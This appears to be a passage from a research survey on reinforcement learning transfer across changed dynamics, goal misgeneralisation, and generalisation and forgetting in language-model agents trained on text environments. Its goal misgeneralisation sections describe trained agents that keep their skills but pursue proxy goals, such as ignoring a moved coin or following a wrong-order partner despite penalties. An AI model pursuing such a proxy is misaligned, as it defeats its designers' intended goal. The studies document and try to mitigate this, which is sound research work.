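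Generating new data can cover situations that neither dataset contains. MOBODY learns a model of the target's dynamics from both datasets and uses it to simulate experience one step at a time, so small errors can accumulate. CEDGE, introduced in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), instead generates whole stretches of a trajectory at once, using a diffusion model trained on source trajectories. As the model removes noise, three terms steer the result towards target dynamics (using DARC's two classifiers), towards high rewards, and away from the behaviour of the policy that collected the source data. CEDGE then discards the least suitable generated trajectories and trains a policy on the rest together with the target data.

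On 32 tasks with changed gravity or friction, CEDGE averaged 47.0, MOBODY 44.6 and pooling 28.2. These figures come from three training runs. An ordinary diffusion planner, trained on both datasets without the steering terms, averaged 27.1, so CEDGE's gain did not come simply from using a diffusion model.

### Similar transitions, different consequences

All these methods judge a source transition mainly by whether it could happen in the target. Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it should be judged by its effect on the estimated value of an action. In their example, a jumping robot lifts its leg the same way in both environments but has a heavier upper body in the target. The two transitions look alike, yet the target robot falls over a few steps later.

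Their method, TABB, trains a value function V on target data alone and a predictor of the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ in the target. The mismatch of a source transition is

| (r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′)) |.

TABB weights each transition in proportion to exp(−mismatch) when it learns action values. The detour with two equally good doors has zero mismatch by this measure, whereas DARC would penalise it heavily.

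To check the measure, Liu and Long replayed 10,000 source actions in the target and calculated the true errors. In both environments they examined, the true error rose with TABB's mismatch. As the optimal transport distance increased, the true error fell in one environment and rose then fell in the other, so the transitions with the largest distances did not have the largest errors.

TABB had an average score of 48.7 on 12 locomotion tasks, compared with 37.6 for MOBODY, 35.4 for OTDF, 27.2 for pooling and 24.8 for DARA. Two tasks account for about 60% of TABB's lead over MOBODY. TABB uses source data only to learn values, and its policy imitates only actions from the target data. When Liu and Long let the policy imitate source actions too, its score on a one-legged robot with restricted joints fell from 64.6 to 23.4.

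The measure is less suitable when outcomes are random. If a bridge holds half the time in both environments, and the reward is 10 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the predictor's best prediction is 5. Every crossing then has a mismatch of 5, even though the dynamics are identical. The simulated robots in these tests have little or no such randomness.

### When source data make the policy worse

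Negative transfer occurs when training on source experience lowers the target return. Detecting it requires a comparison with an agent trained on the target data alone. The main comparisons by Yan and colleagues and by Liu and Long leave out such an agent, but Yang and colleagues included one for the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker. Pooling source and target data did worse than using target data alone in 10 of their 16 settings.

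The table averages their scores over eight moderate changes, which halved or doubled gravity or friction, and eight extreme ones, which set it to a tenth or five times its normal value. Each score is relative to an expert on the same task, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Training data or method | Moderate changes | Extreme changes |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 42.7 | 8.5 |
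| Target only | 40.3 | 51.6 |
| Both, pooled | 48.9 | 19.7 |
| DARA (penalises rewards) | 49.1 | 17.6 |
| MOBODY (simulates the target) | 55.9 | 47.7 |
| CEDGE (generates trajectories) | 47.2 | 56.2 |

Pooling source and target data helped on average when the change in dynamics was moderate, but it scored below training on target data alone in all eight extreme settings. DARA did not reduce this harm on average. MOBODY avoided most of it, but still scored below training on target data alone. Under extreme changes, CEDGE scored 37 points more than pooling but less than 5 points more than training on target data alone, so most of its gain over pooling came from avoiding the harm that pooling caused.

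CEDGE can also lose useful information, because its final policy does not train directly on the source data. For the cheetah at half normal gravity, a policy trained on the source data alone scored 45.0, while CEDGE scored 2.5.

The missing baseline, training on the target data alone, changes how other results look. For the cheetah at five times its normal gravity, LoDADA scored 71.1 and the next-best method in that comparison scored 40.2. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on the target data alone scored 73.8 on this task.

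One safeguard is to adjust how much the agent relies on the source as data from the target arrives. *Cross-Domain Policy Optimization via Bellman Consistency and Hybrid Critics* combines value estimates from the source with estimates learned in the target. The error of each set of estimates is how badly it fits the Bellman equation on target data, and the weight on the source estimates is the target estimates' error divided by the sum of both errors. If the source estimates have an error of 4 and the target estimates an error of 1, the source gets a weight of 0.2. With a hopping robot as the source and a table-wiping arm as the target, the method did no worse than learning from scratch. It needs continuing interaction with the target, so it cannot help when a policy has to work the first time.

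### No method wins across all kinds of change

Papers often test new methods on environments that their own authors built, so Lyu and colleagues created the ODRL benchmark to allow fairer comparisons. It covers changes in friction, gravity, the range of a robot's joints and the size of its limbs, as well as new maze layouts and damaged robot hands. The source and target can each be an environment that the agent interacts with or a fixed dataset, which gives four settings.

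When agents interacted with both environments, they had a million steps in the source and 100,000 in the target. No algorithm was best on every kind of task. PAR, which penalises rewards using a learned representation of the dynamics, was best on the walking and running tasks but failed with the robot hands. Only DARC and a related method that weights transitions by the ratio of their probabilities did comparatively well with the hands. No method achieved a meaningful return in the mazes. A standard algorithm trained on the pooled experience was often a strong competitor.

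The 2026 methods for fixed datasets have higher average scores, but their rankings also vary from task to task. OTDF and MOBODY beat TABB on three of Liu and Long's 12 locomotion tasks. Pooling beat Selective Transition Correction in two of the three comparisons where the half-cheetah's body changed. Judging by matching baseline scores, Yang and colleagues used four of the same tasks as Liu and Long, with five times the normal friction. CEDGE and TABB, which are very different methods, effectively tie on these tasks, with averages of 43.4 and 43.9.

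Small differences between the older methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. For the cheetah at a tenth of normal gravity, the LoDADA paper reports 12.90 for pooling and 9.62 for DARA, while Yang and colleagues report the same two figures swapped.

Larger changes in the dynamics are not always harder to adapt to. Lyu and colleagues found that almost all methods did well on an ant whose ankle joints had the most restricted range in the benchmark. They also found that an expert source dataset did not reliably produce a better target policy than a mediocre one.

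Engineers cannot choose a method by its performance in the source. On an ant task with half the normal friction, VGDF, which filters source transitions by their estimated value, did well in the target but poorly in the source, while DARC did fairly well in the source but poorly in the target.

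## Experiments in which training leaves the goal ambiguous

An agent can keep all its skills in the target and still earn little reward, because it uses them to pursue something else. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even if the source and target have the same reward function.

Suppose a game gives 10 points for touching a coin, and every training level has the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. A different reward function, which gave 10 points for reaching that wall, would have produced the same rewards throughout training. A learning algorithm receives only observations, actions and rewards, so it would learn the same policy from either function. If the coin is somewhere else in the target, the two functions reward different behaviour.

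R_S and R_T are the same function here, so the condition R_S ≈ R_T holds exactly. The problem arises because training depends only on the rewards in situations the agent meets, and the target contains situations it did not meet. The agent can see the coin, and a policy of heading for it is optimal in both environments, so the agent has the information it needs, unlike in the bridge example.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general result about two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training setting. If optimal behaviour for the second goal is very bad for the first in some other setting, then there is a capable agent that performs optimally throughout training and fails in that setting. The proof does not show how often training produces such an agent, so experiments are needed to measure that.

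### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test in CoinRun, a platform game already used to measure the generalisation gap. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which ended the episode. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach.

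The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They had trained on ten times as many levels as agents needed to close the ordinary generalisation gap in Procgen's harder cases. More levels of the same kind could not have helped, because each would also have been consistent with both goals.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often, so seeing it may have influenced them slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and found almost identical scores whether or not the coin was visible.

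When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often, and raising that share increased this further. In their replication, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and the trained agents found coins anywhere.

This remedy is less reliable in other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and these agents still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training improved their performance, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

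### Which goal the agents learned

The goal "reach the end of the level" is ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right.

PPO also trains a second network, the critic, which estimates the value of each situation and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Even a critic that assigned high value to the intended goal might still not be enough to produce a policy that pursued it.

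In another maze, the agents were trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training rewards fit "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well.

A substitute goal can also be a step towards the real one. In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. They sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal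 or can be achieved more often.

Agents can learn the wrong goal even when the training rewards are not perfectly ambiguous. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields destroyed monsters but earned no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after all the monsters had gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not. The short episodes contained evidence about the true goal, since only apples earned reward, but preferring shields reduced the reward so little that training did not correct that preference.

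### When the revealing levels are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalise this situation with a true goal R, a proxy goal R̃ and a set of levels. A level is a context, in the sense of a contextual MDP, that the policy can observe. They classify levels as follows:

- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
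- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns over C less than the best possible true return.

A proxy-distinguishing shift is an increase in the share of C-distinguishing levels, from α in the training distribution to β in the deployment distribution. All other levels are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Their first theorem concerns training that maximises average return, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, so they allow it to end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, one of these policies is optimal for the proxy at deployment and falls more than βC short of the best true return.

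The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α. At deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels. For example, if α is 1%, β is 100% and C is 0.9, the policy is within 0.01 of the best training score but loses over 0.9 at deployment. Like the result on ambiguous goals, this theorem shows only that the failure is possible.

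The second theorem covers training for minimax regret, where an adversary picks the levels on which the current policy has the most regret. If the policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its true return is within ε of the best for any distribution over the levels. This holds because a policy that observes the level can be optimal in every level at once, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. The trained policy's expected regret is therefore at most ε under any distribution.

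If the policy can't observe the level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest maximum regret that any policy can achieve. In the bridge example, this regret is 10/9.

The designer does not need to know what the proxy is, because a policy that pursues the wrong goal has high regret in the levels that reveal it. However, the adversary must be able to produce levels like those the policy will meet at deployment, and the reward function must be correct in them. The method therefore suits a source that can produce the revealing levels but rarely does.

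### Training on the average and training on regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three small maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. Depending on the game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or open chests using keys. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison. Almost all the test levels were distinguishing.

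Training on the average drew levels at random from the training distribution. In the corner and key games, the resulting policies pursued the proxy unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent this.

The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those. PLR⊥ fills its store only from the training distribution, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both need an estimate of the best return achievable in each level. The practical estimate is the highest return seen so far in that level, and an idealised version calculates the best return exactly.

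In the corner game, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact calculations remained robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it succeeded only when its random changes could turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones.

The practical estimate can understate regret. In the key game, chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely achieves a high return there by chance. The best return seen so far is then too low, which makes the estimated regret too small, and the adversary chooses those levels too rarely. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than training on the average.

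Regret-based training also took about twice as long per run, so ordinary training might catch up if given more time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training in the dish game from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. The longer training eventually solved the problem when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. With smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods had done after 200 million steps.

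They also tried an adversary that picks the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In the corner game, the mouse usually could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels this adversary stored, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Worst-case return has the same weakness in the bridge example with the flood.

The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to these games. In the dish game, the observation repeated the dish's position in six layers but gave the cheese's position in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When each had a single layer, even training on the average was fairly robust with very few distinguishing levels.

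### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent adopts when several fit its training. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents trained on one object, while others trained on one and then another. They trained 108 agents this way, and another 190 of which at least some also encountered distractor objects during training. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

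Training did not determine how an agent should choose between, for example, a blue cross and a red diamond, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that a larger difference in scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

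One of the two things that mattered most was how readily the network learned about each feature. Shape usually had more influence than colour. Crosses had the most influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least. An agent trained on red crosses mainly sought crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mainly sought red things.

The order of training also affected which features agents valued. They kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

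Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, reproduces these patterns with a simple simulation of training. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. A fitted matrix M describes how training on one feature affects the value of every other. If g is a list with a 1 for each feature of the training goal and a 0 for the rest, a stage of training changes the feature values by

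(1/τ − current value of the goal) × Mg / (g·Mg),

where τ is a fitted constant of about 0.7. The goal's value therefore ends at 1/τ, or 1.43. A goal that already has a high value when its stage begins causes little further change.

The table applies this rule with Brown and Young's fitted matrix, starting from values of zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
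|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already values a red cross at 0.60, mostly because it is red. The second stage adds only 0.83, so the cross shape gets about a third of the value it would have had without the first stage.

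Across all 298 agents, the full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear-cut cases. The figure was 79.0% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. With those episodes excluded, a version given only the last training stage scored 71.7%, and one given both stages but not their order scored 78.6%. Knowing what an agent had trained on was therefore much more useful than knowing the order, although order clearly mattered in individual cases.

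Brown and Young measured these accuracies on the same agents they used to fit the model, but the model's average error was almost as low on training histories left out of the fitting. A version fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance. Each training history had only one run. All the agents used the same network design and algorithm, so the preference for shapes may be specific to that kind of network.

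### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

A CoinRun agent scores zero whether it falls into a pit or runs past the coin, so return in the target MDP alone doesn't show whether the agent lost a skill or learned the wrong goal. A return well below that of random play suggests a wrong goal but doesn't prove it, because Keshari's Miner agents may have scored that low by getting stuck.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and did far worse than random play. It kept following the partner even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving.

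The two failures need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the environment's transitions and a learned model of the reward. A better transition model should make the agent more competent in unfamiliar situations. But if the reward model is wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

The most direct extra measurement is to score the same behaviour by the suspected proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this for all their policies. The policies with low true returns in the distinguishing levels had high proxy returns there, and they also did well in ordinary levels, so they had kept their skills. Langosco and colleagues similarly counted deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that reached the end without the coin. Both checks require a good guess at the proxy. Making the coin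 invisible tests the simpler question of whether the agent responds to the intended goal at all.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a test that needs only a list of possible goals. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, either that the agent was heading for a goal on the list or that it was following a simple fixed rule based on what was in front of it. The researchers tried the test in a small grid, using paths they had scripted to represent each kind of failure. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead trains a classifier to detect whether a policy looks near-optimal for many sparse reward functions.

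People can read a policy if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout rather than the general task of reaching the goal and avoiding lava. Tests with the goal and lava in new places could check this conclusion.

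Retraining the agent in the target is another way to check whether it kept its capabilities. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the target, and they provisionally define "capable" as needing little tuning compared with learning from scratch. An agent that quickly learns to collect moved coins had probably kept its ability to run and jump. Because this check uses experience from the target, it can be used to explain a zero-shot failure only after the failure has occurred.

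Even with these measurements, the cause may not fit a single category. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose intermediate targets for themselves and then evaluate them. To evaluate a target, the agent has to estimate whether and how it can reach it. An agent that misjudges its own abilities may therefore choose the wrong target, which would look to an observer like a wrong goal.

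## Experiments with language-model agents in new environments

Nearly all the agents described so far began with an untrained policy. A language-model agent starts from a network already trained on a vast amount of text, which gives it some information about what a fridge or a search box is for before it earns any reward. Researchers then train it further by reinforcement learning in a text environment, such as a simulated web shop. At each turn, the environment sends a description of the situation and the model writes a command, usually after some reasoning. If the researchers test the model in a different text environment, the training environment is the source and the test environment is the target.

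### How far the definition fits

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used five public environments.

| Environment | Task | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | find and buy a product that fits a description | search, click |
| SearchQA | answer questions using a search engine | search, answer |
| TextCraft | craft items from the game Minecraft | get, craft, inventory |
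| ALFWorld | do household chores | go to, open, take, heat, clean and others |
| BabyAI | find and move objects in a grid | turn, move forward, pick up and others |

These environments formally share their actions, because every action is a string of text, but each accepts only its own commands. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens." after any invalid command. The requirement of shared actions therefore holds only loosely. As with Reboul and colleagues' masked actions, the difference in valid actions becomes a difference in transitions, which is too large for the simulation lemma to give a useful bound.

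The environments are similar in what their text means. Looking for a shirt in an online shop and looking for a fact with a search engine both require a short query and a careful reading of the results. A language model learns much of this shared structure in pretraining, whereas DARLA had to learn shared structure from images of the task. The rewards are also loosely similar, since each environment rewards the agent for completing the task in its prompt.

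Pretraining also complicates the term "zero-shot", because the pretraining data may describe the target and the model often scores above zero there before any reinforcement learning. It is therefore most useful to compare the model's return in the target before and after training in the source. If the return falls, transfer is negative. The generalisation gap is less informative, because scores in different environments are not on a common scale.

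In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much the interface matters when the tasks stay the same. They varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They combined three versions each of the system prompt, tool names, observations, memory handling and workflow to make 3⁵ = 243 harnesses. One of the tool-name versions used opaque identifiers, which removed clues that a pretrained model could otherwise use.

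A 30-billion-parameter model trained with one harness scored 59.8 with that harness but averaged 48.1 with 18 unseen ones. Bai and colleagues then trained with 18 different harnesses, chosen so that every pairing of component versions appeared equally often. After this training, the scores were 59.6 with the original harness and 58.6 with the unseen ones. However, the unseen harnesses only recombined familiar components. With Claude Code, a harness from outside the set, varied training raised the score only from 46.0 to 49.6.

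*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* distinguishes changes that preserve the "core interaction contract" from changes to an environment's rules. The definition of source and target fits the first kind much better. Moving from WebShop to ALFWorld, for example, changes the rules, the commands and the kind of task.

### Training in one environment and testing in four others

Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the model attempts each task several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that group of attempts, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the outputs in successful attempts more likely, and a penalty helps keep the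 model close to its starting point.

The table shows how many points each model gained or lost, out of 100, compared with its score before this training.

| Training environment | 3B, same environment | 3B, average elsewhere | 7B, same environment | 7B, average elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
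| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the 3B model's score there from 13.2 to 91.8, but its scores elsewhere rose by only 4.9 points on average. Transfer was usually positive but small, with scores rising in 28 of the 40 tests outside the training environment. Results depended heavily on the target environment. All 16 scores rose in TextCraft and BabyAI, but only 6 of 16 rose in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Xi and colleagues attribute this difference to the strict command rules and sparse feedback in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

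The largest gain came from searching, a skill that SearchQA and WebShop share. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the original model pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained model searched for the key details.

Training the 7B model in BabyAI lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available commands at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

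### Task difficulty, sequential training and mixtures

Transfer was much stronger between easy and hard tasks in the same environment. Xi and colleagues classed tasks as easy or hard by how often the original 7B model succeeded. Training on the easy tasks alone raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop, but only from 10.4 to 21.1 in SearchQA. Xi and colleagues favour training on easy tasks before hard ones, but this order gave the best overall score in only 5 of the 10 combinations of model and environment.

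They also trained the 7B model in one environment and then another, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second stage lowered the score in the first environment by 2.0 points on average. The largest fall was in TextCraft, from 80.9 to 71.6 after training in SearchQA. The first stage improved the model's score in the second environment, compared with training there directly, in only 5 of the 20 cases.

Losses could be greater in environments the model had not trained in. After training in ALFWorld, the model scored 72.9 in BabyAI. Further training in WebShop reduced this to 49.7, below the original model's 67.0. A test of forgetting that covers only the training environments would miss this loss.

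Training in the five environments one after another gave final scores similar to those from training on a random mixture of their tasks, though long sequences caused more forgetting in ALFWorld and SearchQA. Both approaches train on every environment, so this comparison measures how well the model retains skills and does not test transfer to a new environment.

### Losses outside the training environment

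Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found mostly negative transfer. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, initially scored close to zero in WebShop and SciWorld, which left no room to measure losses there. They therefore prepared two starting checkpoints:

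- V1 had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop.
- V2 had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on V1's own attempts in ALFWorld and WebShop.

They then trained each checkpoint in one environment for 150 steps. When training started from V2, all 12 scores outside the training environment fell, by 4.4 points on average. When it started from V1, four of the six scores fell and the other two, both on Sokoban, rose slightly.

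The table gives the results for V2 and two properties that Liu and colleagues link to smaller losses. State information richness is how much information the agent must process, which they measured by the length of the state descriptions. Planning complexity is how hard a solution is to plan, which they measured by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps.

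| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Change in same environment | Average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | +20.2 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | +35.7 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | +28.7 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | +60.6 | −6.7 |

The two environments with long descriptions and long attempts caused the smallest losses. Realism seemed to matter less. The score in SciWorld was 13.0 after training in Sokoban and 10.0 after training in ALFWorld, although ALFWorld's chores look much more like laboratory work than Sokoban's box-pushing does.

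Four environments are too few to establish either link, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The number of steps also partly reflects how often V2 failed. Agents may also lose more in other environments when they learn more in the training environment. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained in Sokoban for 300 steps. The gain there rose to 68.4 points and the average loss elsewhere rose to 4.7, still less than the loss after training in ALFWorld. The amount learned therefore cannot fully explain the differences in loss, although longer training in Sokoban did increase the loss elsewhere.

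### Distractors, warm-up and reasoning

To test the effect of richness, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to the observations in about half of the training attempts. The additions were objects such as dirty cups in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop, and objects beyond the walls in Sokoban. The tasks and rewards stayed the same. The method resembles domain randomisation, which varies a simulator's properties during training.

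For V2, the distractors raised seven of nine scores outside the training environment, left one unchanged and lowered one by 0.2 points. The average drop in score shrank from 5.1 points to 2.8. The agent trained in WebShop improved the most, with its ALFWorld score rising from 17.0 to 25.8, above V2's starting score of 21.9. The other eight scores were still below their starting values.

This is better evidence than the correlation across four environments, because Liu and colleagues changed the observations and kept the task fixed. But the text they added was random and irrelevant as well as long, so the benefit may come from learning to ignore distractions. If so, a naturally detailed environment might not have the same effect. They did not run a similar experiment on planning complexity.

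Supervised warm-up helped preserve performance in the environments it covered. Training in Sokoban lowered V1's WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0, but V2's only from 38.3 to 34.0. The warm-up did not cover Sokoban, and training in WebShop lowered V2's Sokoban score from 14.1 to 9.0 but left V1's almost unchanged, at 12.8 compared with 12.5.

Liu and colleagues also repeated the training without step-by-step reasoning. For V2, this lowered the score outside the training environment in 9 of 11 reported comparisons. After training in ALFWorld, the WebShop score was 30.5 with reasoning and 1.0 without. Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. In Sokoban, V2 gained 60.7 points without it and 35.7 with it. The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so some of their lower scores may reflect the test conditions rather than what they learned.

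### Why the two studies differ

The starting checkpoints explain part of the disagreement. Xi and colleagues started with released models, while Liu and colleagues started with checkpoints already trained in some of the test environments, which could lose the skills they had recently learned there. For example, training V1 in ALFWorld lowered its WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.2, but the original Llama model had scored close to zero on WebShop. Xi and colleagues' sequential experiments are a closer comparison, and the score in the first environment fell in 15 of 20 cases.

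The checkpoints cannot explain all the results, because V2's Sokoban scores also fell and neither its warm-up nor V1's training had included Sokoban. The choice of environments also matters, since Xi and colleagues' most consistent gains were in TextCraft and BabyAI, which Liu and colleagues did not use. But the results also differ for the two environments that both studies used. Between WebShop and ALFWorld, scores rose in three of four cases for Xi and colleagues and fell in all four for Liu and colleagues.

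One possible reason is that every prompt in Liu and colleagues' experiments lists the available commands, while in Xi and colleagues' experiments only the BabyAI prompts do. An agent without a list can improve in a new environment just by getting better at writing valid commands. The two groups also measured performance differently. Xi and colleagues averaged eight attempts per task and used graded rewards in WebShop and BabyAI. Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes and averaged the results over the last four checkpoints of three training runs.

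The model family may also matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Neither agent study separated these possible causes, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### Why reinforcement learning causes forgetting

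Cheng and colleagues explain both transfer and forgetting as changes in which strategies a model prefers. In their simplified theory, training keeps only the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, and their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

Suppose a model tries strategy A on 50% of attempts at a target problem, B on 30% and C on 20%, and that only B and C work. Its success rate is 50%. If training eliminates C and keeps A and B in the same proportion, the rate falls to 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. If training leaves only A, the rate falls to zero, and if it leaves only B, the rate rises to 100%. Cheng and colleagues tested models on reasoning problems, not as agents, but an agent's habit of choosing from a list of commands could cause forgetting in the same way.

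Supervised fine-tuning generally causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original model. In its experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting for both methods. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52.

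The same difference appears in larger agents. *PivotRL* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model separately for customer service conversations, software engineering, terminal use and web browsing. Supervised training on expert recordings made the model worse in other domains, and the paper's version of reinforcement learning nearly eliminated these losses using the same recordings. Forgetting can also occur within one training run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) compared 100 checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter search agent and found a persistent gap in their abilities.

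### Larger models and more environments

Results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, may not hold for larger ones. The evidence from larger models mostly concerns training in many environments at once. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning for a very large model in 1,827 synthetic environments, each with its own tools and automatic checks. The training substantially improved performance on three tool-use benchmarks with unfamiliar environments. Reinforcement learning in only code and search environments did not improve performance on these benchmarks, so the model's size alone did not make narrow training transfer.

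*Rufus-Air* (2026) also used synthetic tool environments, and its scores on two outside agent benchmarks rose by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Its scores on the four other benchmarks it monitored, including mathematics and coding, held steady or rose slightly. By contrast, *SEAL* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 examples from one tool-use benchmark raised Qwen2.5 models' average scores on unfamiliar tools by only about a point.

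*Agent-World* (2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. Its 8-billion-parameter agent scored 8.9% on the MCP-Mark tool-use benchmark, compared with 5.8% for a general model with 235 billion parameters. But the agent had first been trained to imitate 40,000 recorded attempts by another model, so this comparison cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

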